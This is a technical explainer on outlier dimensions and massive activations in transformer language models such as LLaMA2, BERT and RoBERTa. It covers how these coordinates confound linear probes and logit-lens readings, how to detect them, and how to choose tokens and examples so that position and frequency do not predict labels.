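# Outlier dimensions as confounds in linear probes and logit-lens readings of language models

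## Background: hidden states, outlier dimensions and two ways of reading them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers commonly use two tools to read these states. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to detect some property of the text. The logit lens converts hidden states into words using the model's own output step. In most language models, a few entries in these lists, called outlier dimensions, are far larger or vary far more than the rest. Their values often track how far into the text a word is or how common the word is. A probe can therefore score well using those signals alone, and outlier dimensions can make the logit lens show words that have little to do with the text.

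### What a hidden state is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates.

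A block adds its output to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. If $h_j$ is the vector that enters block $j$ and $F_j$ is the computation of that block, then

$$h_{j+1} = h_j + F_j(\mathrm{norm}(h_j)).$$

The hidden state at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that when one block adds a huge value to a coordinate, the value stays there until a later block adds its opposite.

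The function "norm" rescales the vector before each block. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation and adds a learned bias $\beta$. *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, gives the two side by side; in the notation used here they are

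$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned gain $g$ has one multiplier per coordinate, which starts at 1, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) notes for LayerNorm, and changes during training. All coordinates share one denominator, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others in the normalized vector.

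After the last block, the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### A probe and a lens

To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property, say whether a sentence is in the past tense, and collects labelled examples. The model processes the examples, and the researcher saves the hidden states from one layer and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

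$$w\cdot h + b$$

is positive for one class and negative for the other. High accuracy on examples held back from the fitting is meant to show that the information is present in the hidden state, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract. It doesn't show that the model makes any use of the information.

The logit lens needs no training and no labels. It takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

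$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The words with the highest probability are meant to show which continuation the hidden state makes most likely so far. Strictly, they are what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Reading them as the content of layer $\ell$ assumes that early and late layers represent information in the same way, which is often untrue.

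### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The literature describes two kinds of extreme value that require different precautions. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are extreme, or vary far more than those of other coordinates, for most tokens. A massive activation is a huge, nearly constant value that appears in a fixed coordinate at only a few tokens.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of the second. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline. Over 100 sequences, the largest value averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) and the second largest averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83), while the median magnitude in the same hidden states was about 0.2. Both extremes appear abruptly in the output of layer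 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B, where the largest reaches about 7,000, also has them at words like "and" and "of".

Values this constant can't carry much information about the text, yet the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, its ability to predict text collapsed, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the same values to their averages, accuracy stayed at 69%. The activations work like a bias, a constant that a computation adds regardless of its input. The experiment changed these values while the model was running, but zeroing coordinates in a saved copy of the hidden state before giving it to a probe doesn't affect the model.

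Sun, Chen and colleagues also checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. They used an earlier criterion, which counts a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude is above 6 at more than a quarter of the layers and 6% of the tokens. This is looser than requiring large magnitudes at most tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, 10 dimensions met the criterion, and in LLaMA2-13B, 25 did, but none of them contained a massive activation.

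Ranking coordinates by variance can still blur the distinction. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the top dimension holds about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, whereas an even split over 4,096 coordinates would give each one 0.02%. If one token in a hundred has a value of 2,557 in coordinate 1415 and the rest have values near zero there, the variance of that coordinate is about 65,000. That is some sixty times the combined variance of 4,096 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5. Including or excluding first tokens can therefore change which coordinate ranks first.

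The choice of tokens may also explain a mismatch between published maximum values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of around 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B. Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.8% of the tokens in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first in the sequence.

### Where massive activations come from

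Several studies from 2026 trace the extremes to particular computations. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes them into the residual stream and the feed-forward block of layer 31 writes values of similar size and opposite sign, which fits the span that the 2024 measurements gave. A feed-forward block of this type multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the coordinates that spike, the output is roughly

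$$\lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction that all the spiking coordinates share, and $\lambda$ is very large. Only a token whose normalized state lies close to $s$ sets off the spike. The first token almost always does. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map pushes it towards $s$. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and follow the same route.

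The formula above treats the nonlinear function inside the block as if it left its input unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this approximately true in only one of six models. In their account, a single coordinate of the block's input switches on massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 for the first token of a sample text, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the block random numbers, and massive activations appeared in the output when the largest number was in coordinate 894 but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. Because the random inputs had no meaning, this is good evidence about what triggers massive activations in this block.

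In every account, massive activations appear early and suddenly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace them to a single layer in each of ten models, ranging from layer 2 in Mistral-7B to layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues allow for one or two blocks. When Shi and colleagues removed that layer's feed-forward block, large values still arose but faded in deeper layers. When they removed only the normalization before the block, the massive activation remained but was much smaller.

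Massive activations usually come with attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention of later tokens regardless of the sink's own content. The weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for the spare attention because normalization turns its hidden state into almost the same vector in every text, and many heads learn to direct attention there. With values of 2,557 and −1,507, the root mean square of the hidden state is about 46. Before the gain is applied, dividing by 46 leaves these two coordinates at roughly 55 and −32 and reduces a coordinate of typical size 0.2 to 0.004. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before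 it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

None of this explains why the extremes lie along single coordinates. Blocks read from and write to the residual stream through full matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and have the same model in different coordinates. In an arbitrary set of coordinates, a large feature would spread out, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each. A value of 2,557 would become 4,096 values of about 40. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what breaks this symmetry in a model with 200 million parameters. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, so LayerNorm was not the cause. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. It performed as well as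 a model without the rotation, but the extremes no longer lined up with the coordinates of the stream, only with those inside the blocks. That result counts against rounding error as the cause. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special, though Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional.

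Later work has strengthened the case. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients first, and reports that it removes outlier activations with no loss of performance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the raw gradients sustaining the large coordinates in Pythia are about a hundred times too weak to withstand weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights during training. After Adam's rescaling they are strong enough. They also compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed, and no two copies shared any of their top three coordinates. A list of extreme coordinates therefore applies only to the trained model it came from. The list is stable within a run, and one copy had settled on its top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

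Alignment with the coordinates matters less for a probe than for the remedies, because a weighted sum can pick out a rotated direction as easily as a single coordinate. Setting a coordinate to zero, or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, works well only if the problem is confined to a few coordinates.

Changing the architecture can partly solve the problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the normalization. Adding an RMSNorm to the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and replacing normalization with an element-wise function cut it to 153. Neither change made the models' predictions worse. Attention sinks remained, so a model can have sinks without massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) also reports that architectural changes made activations much smaller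 in models still trained with Adam.

Two other studies found the pattern harder to remove. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream into a scratch channel and a protected channel, and the unembedding matrix decoded only the protected one. The outlier came back in the protected channel, though it was smaller than in a standard transformer and more concentrated on the first token. This bears on the logit lens because the outlier returned in the vector that the model turns into words, but the result is suggestive at best, since the models had 160 and 290 million parameters and each configuration was trained only once.

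In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined models that alternate ordinary attention with a linear kind that needs less compute, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. They found massive activations in all 12 public checkpoints, which ranged up to 397 billion parameters. The activations peaked just before each ordinary attention layer. In the team's experimental models, they fell between these layers when the layers were sparse. Adding gates to the output of the attention layers made the activations much smaller but didn't change the pattern. The long plateau in LLaMA2-7B is therefore a poor guide to which layers of a newer model are affected.

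### Two ways to be misled

A probe can be accurate without detecting the intended concept. Suppose a researcher represents each text by the average of its tokens' hidden states, as is common, and trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones. In LLaMA2-7B, if a text has no period or newline, coordinate 1415 of the average will be about 2,557 divided by the number of tokens: 128 for a text of 20 tokens and 64 for one of 40. If the false statements in the collection tend to be longer, the probe can classify many of the statements correctly from this coordinate alone. Held-out examples from the same collection won't expose the error, because they have the same imbalance. Length is a confound here, meaning a property other than the intended concept that predicts the label in the data. Outlier dimensions can also let a probe rely on confounds at ordinary tokens, to the extent that these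 dimensions track position or frequency.

With a logit lens, a single coordinate can decide the word list. Under RMSNorm the logit of vocabulary token $v$ is a sum over coordinates,

$$\sum_i W_U[v,i]\; g_i\; \frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)},$$

where RMS is the denominator of the RMSNorm formula. If one coordinate contributes a factor of 55 and most others 0.004, the ranking of words largely follows one column of $W_U$, and it will be much the same for every text. In LLaMA2-7B the late layers cancel the massive activations before the model applies $W_U$, so the lens multiplies $W_U$ by a kind of vector that the model itself never gives it. An outlier dimension has a milder effect at ordinary tokens, where it can push the same words up or down at position after position.

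The size of the push depends on the gain and on the entries of $W_U$, either of which could be close to zero for the coordinate in question. The gain alone seems unlikely to correct the reading. In a small model, at the layer with the largest massive activation, McClendon and colleagues measured gains of 0.65 to 0.84 for the eight largest coordinates, against a median of about 1.25. Relative to the median, gains in this range shrink the coordinates by at most about half, while their values can be thousands of times too large.

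## Finding the outlier dimensions and testing what they track

The dimensions that can mislead a linear probe or logit lens depend on the trained model. Before using either tool, a researcher has to find the outlier dimensions in the model being studied and test what their values track.

### Measuring every coordinate

The measurement needs no labels. A researcher runs the model on a few thousand passages from the source that will supply the probe's examples, saves the hidden states at every layer, and computes four numbers for each coordinate: its mean $\mu_i$, its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, its largest absolute value, and its share of the layer's total variance,

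$$s_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

The mean identifies a coordinate that sits far from zero at every token, the variance share identifies one that varies widely from token to token, and the maximum shows spikes at rare tokens. In the 16-bit format float16, the largest number is 65,504, so squaring any value above 256 overflows. Converting the hidden states to 32 bits before squaring them avoids this.

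It helps to compute all four numbers twice, once over all tokens and once without the first token of each passage, because a massive activation there can dominate the variance. Dropping first tokens isn't always enough, since some models also have massive activations at periods or common words. Excluding every token whose hidden-state norm is many times the median is safer.

Outlier dimensions change from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own list. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, averaged the hidden states at each layer of BERT-large, an encoder that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. Coordinate 896 stood out in layers 1 to 10, 678 in layers 10 to 17, 122 in layers 16 to 19 and 928 in layers 19 to 23. The final layer had no outlier. The outliers also change across layers in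 newer decoder models, which read left to right and predict the next token. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined eight of these models and found that most outliers in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers.

### Published thresholds select different coordinates

Sun, Chen and colleagues counted a coordinate in LLaMA2 as an outlier if its magnitude was above 6 at enough layers and tokens. This fixed threshold is easy to apply, but which coordinates pass it depends on the scale of the model's activations. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, report that the most variable coordinate of the sentence vectors has a variance of about 3,512 in GPT-2 and 4.9 in BERT. If a coordinate's values are roughly normal with a mean near zero and a variance of 4.9, its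 magnitude is above 6 at fewer than one token in a hundred.

Macocco and colleagues use a threshold that adapts to the scale of each layer's values. They rank the absolute values of all coordinates across all tokens in a layer, and call a coordinate an outlier if its median absolute value falls in the top 1%. Such a coordinate has a top-1% value at half or more of the tokens, so at most 2% of coordinates can qualify, or 102 out of 5,120. They found between 4 and 38 outliers in the last layer of each of their eight models.

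Rudman and colleagues look only at spread. They count a coordinate if its variance is at least five times the average over all coordinates.

A made-up layer shows how much these rules differ. The passages are 100 tokens long, and all but three of the layer's 4,096 coordinates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Of the other three, one stays close to 8 at every token, another varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3, and the last is 2,557 at the first token and ordinary elsewhere. We assume the other layers look the same, so only the share of tokens matters for the fixed threshold.

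| Coordinate | Magnitude above 6 at 6% of tokens | Top 1% at half of tokens | 5 times average variance, all tokens | 5 times average variance, first tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always close to 8 | selected | selected | no | no |
| Around zero, standard deviation 3 | no (passes 6 at 4.6% of tokens) | selected | no | selected |
| 2,557 at the first token only | no | no | selected | no |

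No coordinate appears in every column. The variance rule selects the spike coordinate when the first tokens are included, and the coordinate with a standard deviation of 3 when they are excluded. With the first tokens, the spike coordinate has a variance of about 65,000, which raises the average over all coordinates from 0.25 to 16 and the threshold to 80. The other coordinate has a variance of only 9, so it falls far below that threshold. Without the first tokens, the threshold drops to about 1.3, and the same variance exceeds it.

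Something similar may happen in real models. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so a single variance of 3,512 adds 4.6 to the average and raises the threshold to at least 23. Other coordinates with large variances can fall below that and be missed. Rudman and colleagues counted 62 outlier dimensions in BERT across all their training runs and only 8 in GPT-2, and this effect may explain some of the gap. Comparing each variance with the median variance removes the problem, because one extreme coordinate has almost no effect on the median.

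In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched the model's weights rather than its hidden states. BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of each layer, so its learned gain and bias set the scale of every coordinate a probe would read. They selected coordinates where both parameters were at least three standard deviations from their means in at least half of the layers. In the BERT-base checkpoint trained on lowercased text, two coordinates met this rule, 308 and 381. They had to loosen the rule for other models, to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook retrained on more text. A coordinate like 122 in BERT-large, whose values are extreme in only about four layers, would fail even the looser rule if its weights were extreme only in those same layers.

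The method doesn't transfer well to decoders because GPT-2 and most later decoder models normalize the input of each block and leave the residual stream unnormalized. For GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues had to alter the weights of the feed-forward output layer instead.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, added another condition: removing the coordinate from the model must do at least five times the usual damage on a sentence-reasoning task. That condition suits the study of how models work, but it is the wrong filter for a probe, because a coordinate that hardly affects the model's predictions still reaches the probe at full size. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, zeroed coordinates one at a time in each of the last four layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Zeroing the coordinates that dominated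 the cosine similarity between hidden states hardly changed the models' predictions.

For a linear probe, a coordinate's variance matters most, because the constant $b$ can cancel a coordinate that adds the same amount to every score. For the logit lens, a constant coordinate matters too, because it enters the logits and the shared denominator of the normalization. Timkey and van Schijndel make the same distinction for cosine similarity: a large constant coordinate raises the similarity of every pair of tokens, while a coordinate with a large variance determines which pairs look similar. In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 has both effects. Its mean is 180, while the other coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel left it out, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones.

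### Why two studies name different coordinates of BERT

Luo et al. locate BERT's outlier in coordinate 557, while Kovaleva et al. and Puccetti et al. name coordinates 308 and 381. The main reason for the difference is that Luo et al. used the cased version of BERT-base, which keeps capital letters, and the other two teams used the uncased version. Google trained the two versions separately, and an outlier's location depends on the training run. Luo et al. also used a different criterion, looking for the smallest value in each hidden state.

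In RoBERTa-base, Luo and colleagues found the extreme values at coordinates 77 and 588, and Puccetti and colleagues found the same two by a different method, using the model's weights and the damage from disabling dimensions. In another copy of BERT-base, trained from a different random start, Puccetti and colleagues found outliers at 218 and 674. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two repositories offered checkpoints of the same BERT-base configuration with outliers in different places and with opposite signs, so a model's name doesn't always identify its outliers.

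Even within one model, different criteria can pick out different outlier dimensions. A supplement to *Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing* counts extreme activations in BERT and finds them in seven coordinates: 123, 180, 225, 308, 381, 526 and 720. The list includes 308 and 381, the two coordinates from *BERT Busters*, but most of the extreme activations are in 180 and 720. A researcher who removed only 308 and 381 before probing this model would leave most of the extreme activations in place.

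### Correlating a coordinate with position, frequency and token type

The next step is to test whether each selected coordinate tracks the token's position in the passage, the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, or its type (special token, punctuation or ordinary word). A plain correlation is a reasonable start, but it can badly understate a relationship.

Suppose a coordinate takes one value at the first token and another everywhere else. Its correlation with position in 128-token passages is only about 0.15 in absolute value, even though it identifies the first token perfectly. Comparing the coordinate's average at position 0, at position 1 and in a few broader bands of later positions reveals this pattern.

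Frequency causes a different problem because a few tokens are far more common than the rest. For example, if six tokens occur 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million times, and a coordinate rises by one unit at each step, its Pearson correlation is 1 with log frequency but 0.71 with raw frequency. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits, whereas Spearman's compares ranks and is 1 in both cases. The frequencies are usually estimates, since few developers publish their training data. Macocco and colleagues, for example, counted tokens in a Wikipedia collection for models trained on much broader text.

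The three properties also overlap. Periods are common and never open a sentence, and the special tokens of BERT are both very common and fixed in place. A coordinate that tracks one property will correlate with the others. A regression with all three at once separates them as far as the data allow:

$$h_i = a + \beta\,\log f + \gamma_{\mathrm{position\ band}} + \delta_{\mathrm{type}} + \text{error},$$

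where $f$ is the token's frequency and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ take one value per band and per type. If the share of variance that the regression explains drops sharply when the researcher leaves out position, the coordinate carries positional information that frequency and type can't supply. Running the same regression on randomly chosen coordinates gives a baseline. With a hundred thousand tokens almost any correlation is statistically significant, so the size relative to that baseline is what counts.

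One can also test the effect of position directly by placing the same sentence after unrelated prefixes of different lengths and measuring how the coordinate changes at the same words. Using several prefixes of each length averages out the effect of their content.

### Evidence on position

The first version of Luo's study sampled one token from each of 1,000 movie-review sentences and took its vector at each of BERT's 12 layers. Coordinate 557 had the smallest value in 96.3% of these 12,000 vectors (96.6% in the expanded version). In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the largest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the smallest in 87.7%. The exceptions were the special tokens that open each input, which had their smallest value in coordinate 453 or 551.

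A coordinate that holds the minimum nearly everywhere need not track position at all. To test for that, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a token's position from its hidden state and then looked at which coordinates drove the prediction. With hidden state $v$, the probe's score for position $p$ is

$$\sum_i w_{p,i}\,v_i + b_p.$$

Earlier work had ranked coordinates by the size of their weight, $|w_i|$. Luo and colleagues used the size of the product, $|w_i v_i|$, which they call the contribution. The difference matters most for outliers, because a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect, and ranking by weight hides it. Suppose an outlier coordinate has the value 10 and the weight 0.05, and an ordinary one has the value 0.2 and the weight 0.5. By weight, the ordinary coordinate looks ten times as important, but it adds only 0.1 to the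 score, while the outlier adds 0.5.

The contribution $|w_i v_i|$ can be large even when the coordinate does nothing to distinguish one token from another. If the outlier is 10 at every token and its weight is 0.05, it adds 0.5 to every score. Luo and colleagues note that their outlier values vary little across vectors. A better measure is $|w_i|\,\sigma_i$, the typical change in the score as the coordinate varies. The size of $v_i$ reflects its spread only after the coordinates are centred, so a high $|w_i v_i|$ on raw hidden states is weaker evidence of a positional signal than it looks.

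Luo and colleagues conclude from the contributions that the outliers come from position embeddings, the learned vectors, one per position, that BERT and RoBERTa add to the token vectors at the input. In BERT, they trace coordinate 557 to the special token that opens every input. That token always occupies the first position, so BERT can't show whether the coordinate responds to the position or to the token. RoBERTa has a similar opening token, but its outliers also come from the embeddings of other positions, which suggests that they respond to position. Luo and colleagues argue that a value learned for one position reaches all the others because of LayerNorm, which applies the same gain and bias at every position. They consider LayerNorm's role clear, but say that how its parameters reproduce the positional information deserves further study.

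Their main causal evidence comes from training RoBERTa-base from scratch twice, for 200,000 steps each time, once with position embeddings and once without. Outliers appeared only in the first model. This result is less convincing because the second model had barely learned to predict text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, was 354, against 4.3 for the first model. This gap is expected, because an encoder that reads in both directions has no information about word order without position embeddings.

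The missing outliers could therefore be a result of failed learning, a possibility that *BERT Busters* supports. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a medium-sized BERT and saw the extreme gains and biases begin to emerge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss and perplexity began to fall. A model whose perplexity never falls far might not develop outliers, whatever its position embeddings. A fairer comparison would use an architecture that can learn without position embeddings, such as a left-to-right decoder. In a decoder, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, which gives the model some information about order even when nothing encodes it explicitly.

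Kovaleva and colleagues also report some evidence against the positional account. They zeroed selected coordinates of uncased BERT's input embeddings, including the position embeddings, and of the parameters of the normalization that follows. The distortion in later layers remained, so those layers of the trained model can produce the extreme values without those inputs. The experiment can't rule out that position embeddings started the process during training, and it used a different checkpoint from the one in which Luo and colleagues found coordinate 557.

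### Evidence on frequency

Puccetti and colleagues ran uncased BERT-base on the validation part of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. At every layer, they correlated the values of coordinates 308 and 381 with each token's frequency in an approximation of BERT's training data, which combined Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Both correlations were much higher than those for random coordinates. The correlation for coordinate 308 was strong in the early layers and weak in the last ones, while the correlation for coordinate 381 was close to zero in the first and last layers and peaked in the middle, around layers 4 to 6.

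Special tokens were an obvious possible explanation for the pattern, since they are among the most frequent tokens and occupy fixed positions. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the measurement without them, and the overall pattern held. The same analysis of RoBERTa-base gave similar results for coordinates 77 and 588.

The highest Pearson correlation with raw frequency that Puccetti and colleagues found in BERT was about 0.5, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variance. Log frequency might well give a higher figure. Even a quarter of the variance can be a strong signal for a probe if the coordinate's values vary very widely and the texts of one class contain more rare words.

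To test whether frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three medium-sized BERT models from the same starting weights. They measured each model's accuracy on a sentence-reasoning task before and after removing its most damaging outlier.

| Training text | Full model | Without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| One separator token per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
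| A separator after every sentence, and many common words replaced by random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the word frequencies cut the loss from 12.7 points to 2.4, which supports a causal role for frequency. The second row is harder to explain this way. It has roughly a tenth as many separator tokens as the first, so if their high frequency were contributing to the outlier, removing the outlier should do less harm, but it did far more. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with one outlier depends on it more heavily than a model with two.

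Like the experiment that removed position embeddings, this one altered training in a way that produced a worse model. The flaw is much smaller here, because the model still works after a drop from 79.6% to 76.8%, while the model without position embeddings, with a perplexity of 354, does not. But the table measures how much removing a coordinate harms the model, and a probe's user needs to know how much the coordinate varies with frequency. The two can differ even within a single model. Removing coordinate 308 harmed BERT's word predictions most in the last layers, where the coordinate's correlation with frequency was weakest.

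Puccetti and colleagues also looked for outliers in transformers trained on other kinds of data. They found none in a protein model and an audio model, both with vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens, and took this as a sign that skewed token frequencies cause outliers. But they also found outliers in a vision transformer, which cuts images into patches and has no vocabulary. Token frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, though images may have skewed statistics of their own.

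In RoBERTa, Luo and colleagues trace dimensions 77 and 588 to position, while Puccetti and colleagues show that the same dimensions correlate with token frequency. Each study tested one property without controlling for the other. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude other variables, and they suggest that both mechanisms may be at work. Their argument rests on where in the network each outlier causes damage, which is only indirect evidence about position. Regressing RoBERTa's hidden states on position and frequency together would test the suggestion more directly.

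### Decoder models and rotary positions

BERT and RoBERTa differ from current language models in ways that affect both results. They attend in both directions, and they add a position embedding to the hidden state at the input. Most current decoders use rotary positions, which rotate the query and key vectors inside each attention block by an angle that depends on position and add nothing positional to the hidden state itself. These models therefore lack the route that Luo and colleagues propose, from a position embedding through LayerNorm to the rest of the network. Position can still affect the hidden state through attention, and the massive activation at the first token is the clearest example of a coordinate that depends on position.

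In GPT-2, an older decoder with learned position embeddings, much of the effect may come from the first token. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the most variable coordinate of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet over 10,000 Wikipedia tokens, separating tokens at position 0, periods and all other tokens. In many cases the distribution had two peaks, one of which came from a particular position or token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, against 0.62 for pairs elsewhere. The plots show that the first token differs from the others, but not that the coordinate keeps changing steadily along the text. Of these two position effects, a probe whose data excludes first tokens would be exposed only to the steady change.

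The study by Macocco and colleagues covers eight models much closer to current ones, including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly all of them use rotary positions. Macocco and colleagues correlated the last layer's coordinates with the frequency of the token that the model predicts next, whereas Puccetti and colleagues, working on BERT, used the frequency of the token that the model is reading. Most ordinary coordinates had correlations near zero, while those of the outliers spread much more widely in both directions, which fits the finding that last-layer outliers favour frequent words. A researcher testing a decoder should therefore include both frequencies in the regression. Early layers presumably depend more on the current token and late layers on the next one, but the BERT and decoder results can't confirm this because they come from different models.

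The same study doesn't show whether outlier dimensions track position. Macocco and colleagues gave each model 100 words of context and read only the last token, so position hardly varied and first tokens were never measured. Anyone who probes a rotary decoder needs to run the position test on that model rather than rely on results from BERT.

Fine-tuning is a reason to repeat the tests. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's top three outlier dimensions stayed the same after fine-tuning, but in the smallest Pythia models, no outlier dimension recurred in more than 70% of the runs. Even when the same dimensions remain outliers, what they track can change. When Puccetti and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the sentence-reasoning task, the highest correlation with frequency fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

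Some of an outlier dimension's variance may reflect the task itself. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then tried to do each task with a single threshold on the most variable coordinate. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7% in GPT-2. In BERT it fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, although on one task BERT's fifth most variable coordinate alone came within 1% of the full model. A high-variance coordinate can thus carry the property that the probe is meant to find. This is much less likely in a model not trained on the task, and Luo and colleagues found that clipping the outliers (setting them to zero) barely changed classification accuracy in BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The label still belongs in the regression, alongside position, frequency and type, because if a coordinate predicts the label after controlling for the other three,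 clipping it would remove part of the signal along with the confound.

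## Choosing tokens and examples so that position and frequency do not predict the label

An outlier dimension can give a probe the label only if two conditions hold together. Its value has to track a property such as position or frequency, and that property has to differ between the classes in the sample. Suppose a coordinate $h$ is related to the label $y$ only through a property $z$, and its average changes linearly with $z$. The correlations then multiply:

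$$\mathrm{corr}(h,y)=\mathrm{corr}(h,z)\cdot\mathrm{corr}(z,y).$$

If either factor is zero, the coordinate gives the probe no information about the label. The trained model largely determines how $h$ depends on $z$, but the researcher can choose which tokens to read so that $z$ does not vary, or which examples to include so that $z$ is unrelated to $y$.

### Averaging turns a spike into a length signal

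Averaging a text's hidden states turns a spike at the first token into a measure of length, as in the earlier example from LLaMA2-7B. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and near zero at all others, its average over $n$ tokens is about $1000/n$, or 100 for 10 tokens and 50 for 20.

Even a one-token difference in length is visible in short texts. Going from 20 to 21 tokens lowers the outlier dimension's average by 2.4. By comparison, if an ordinary dimension varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 20 tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.11. Going from 200 to 201 tokens lowers the outlier dimension's average by only 0.025, which is too small to see among the variation of the other tokens.

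The spike itself often adds no noise, because many models begin every input with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In a decoder, as Su and colleagues note, the hidden states of a fixed first token don't depend on the text that follows, so the spike has the same value in every text.

Some models also have massive activations at later periods, commas and words like "of". The average activation then depends on how many of these tokens a text has, as well as on its length. In a 100-token text, five spikes of 1,000 add 50 to the average, and ten add 100. A probe could use this difference to separate text with short sentences from text with long ones.

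Averaging over all tokens is still common. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) averages over all non-padding tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and other models, partly to reduce the positional bias that comes from reading the end of an instruction. But this can create another positional problem if the average includes the first token and the conditions differ in length.

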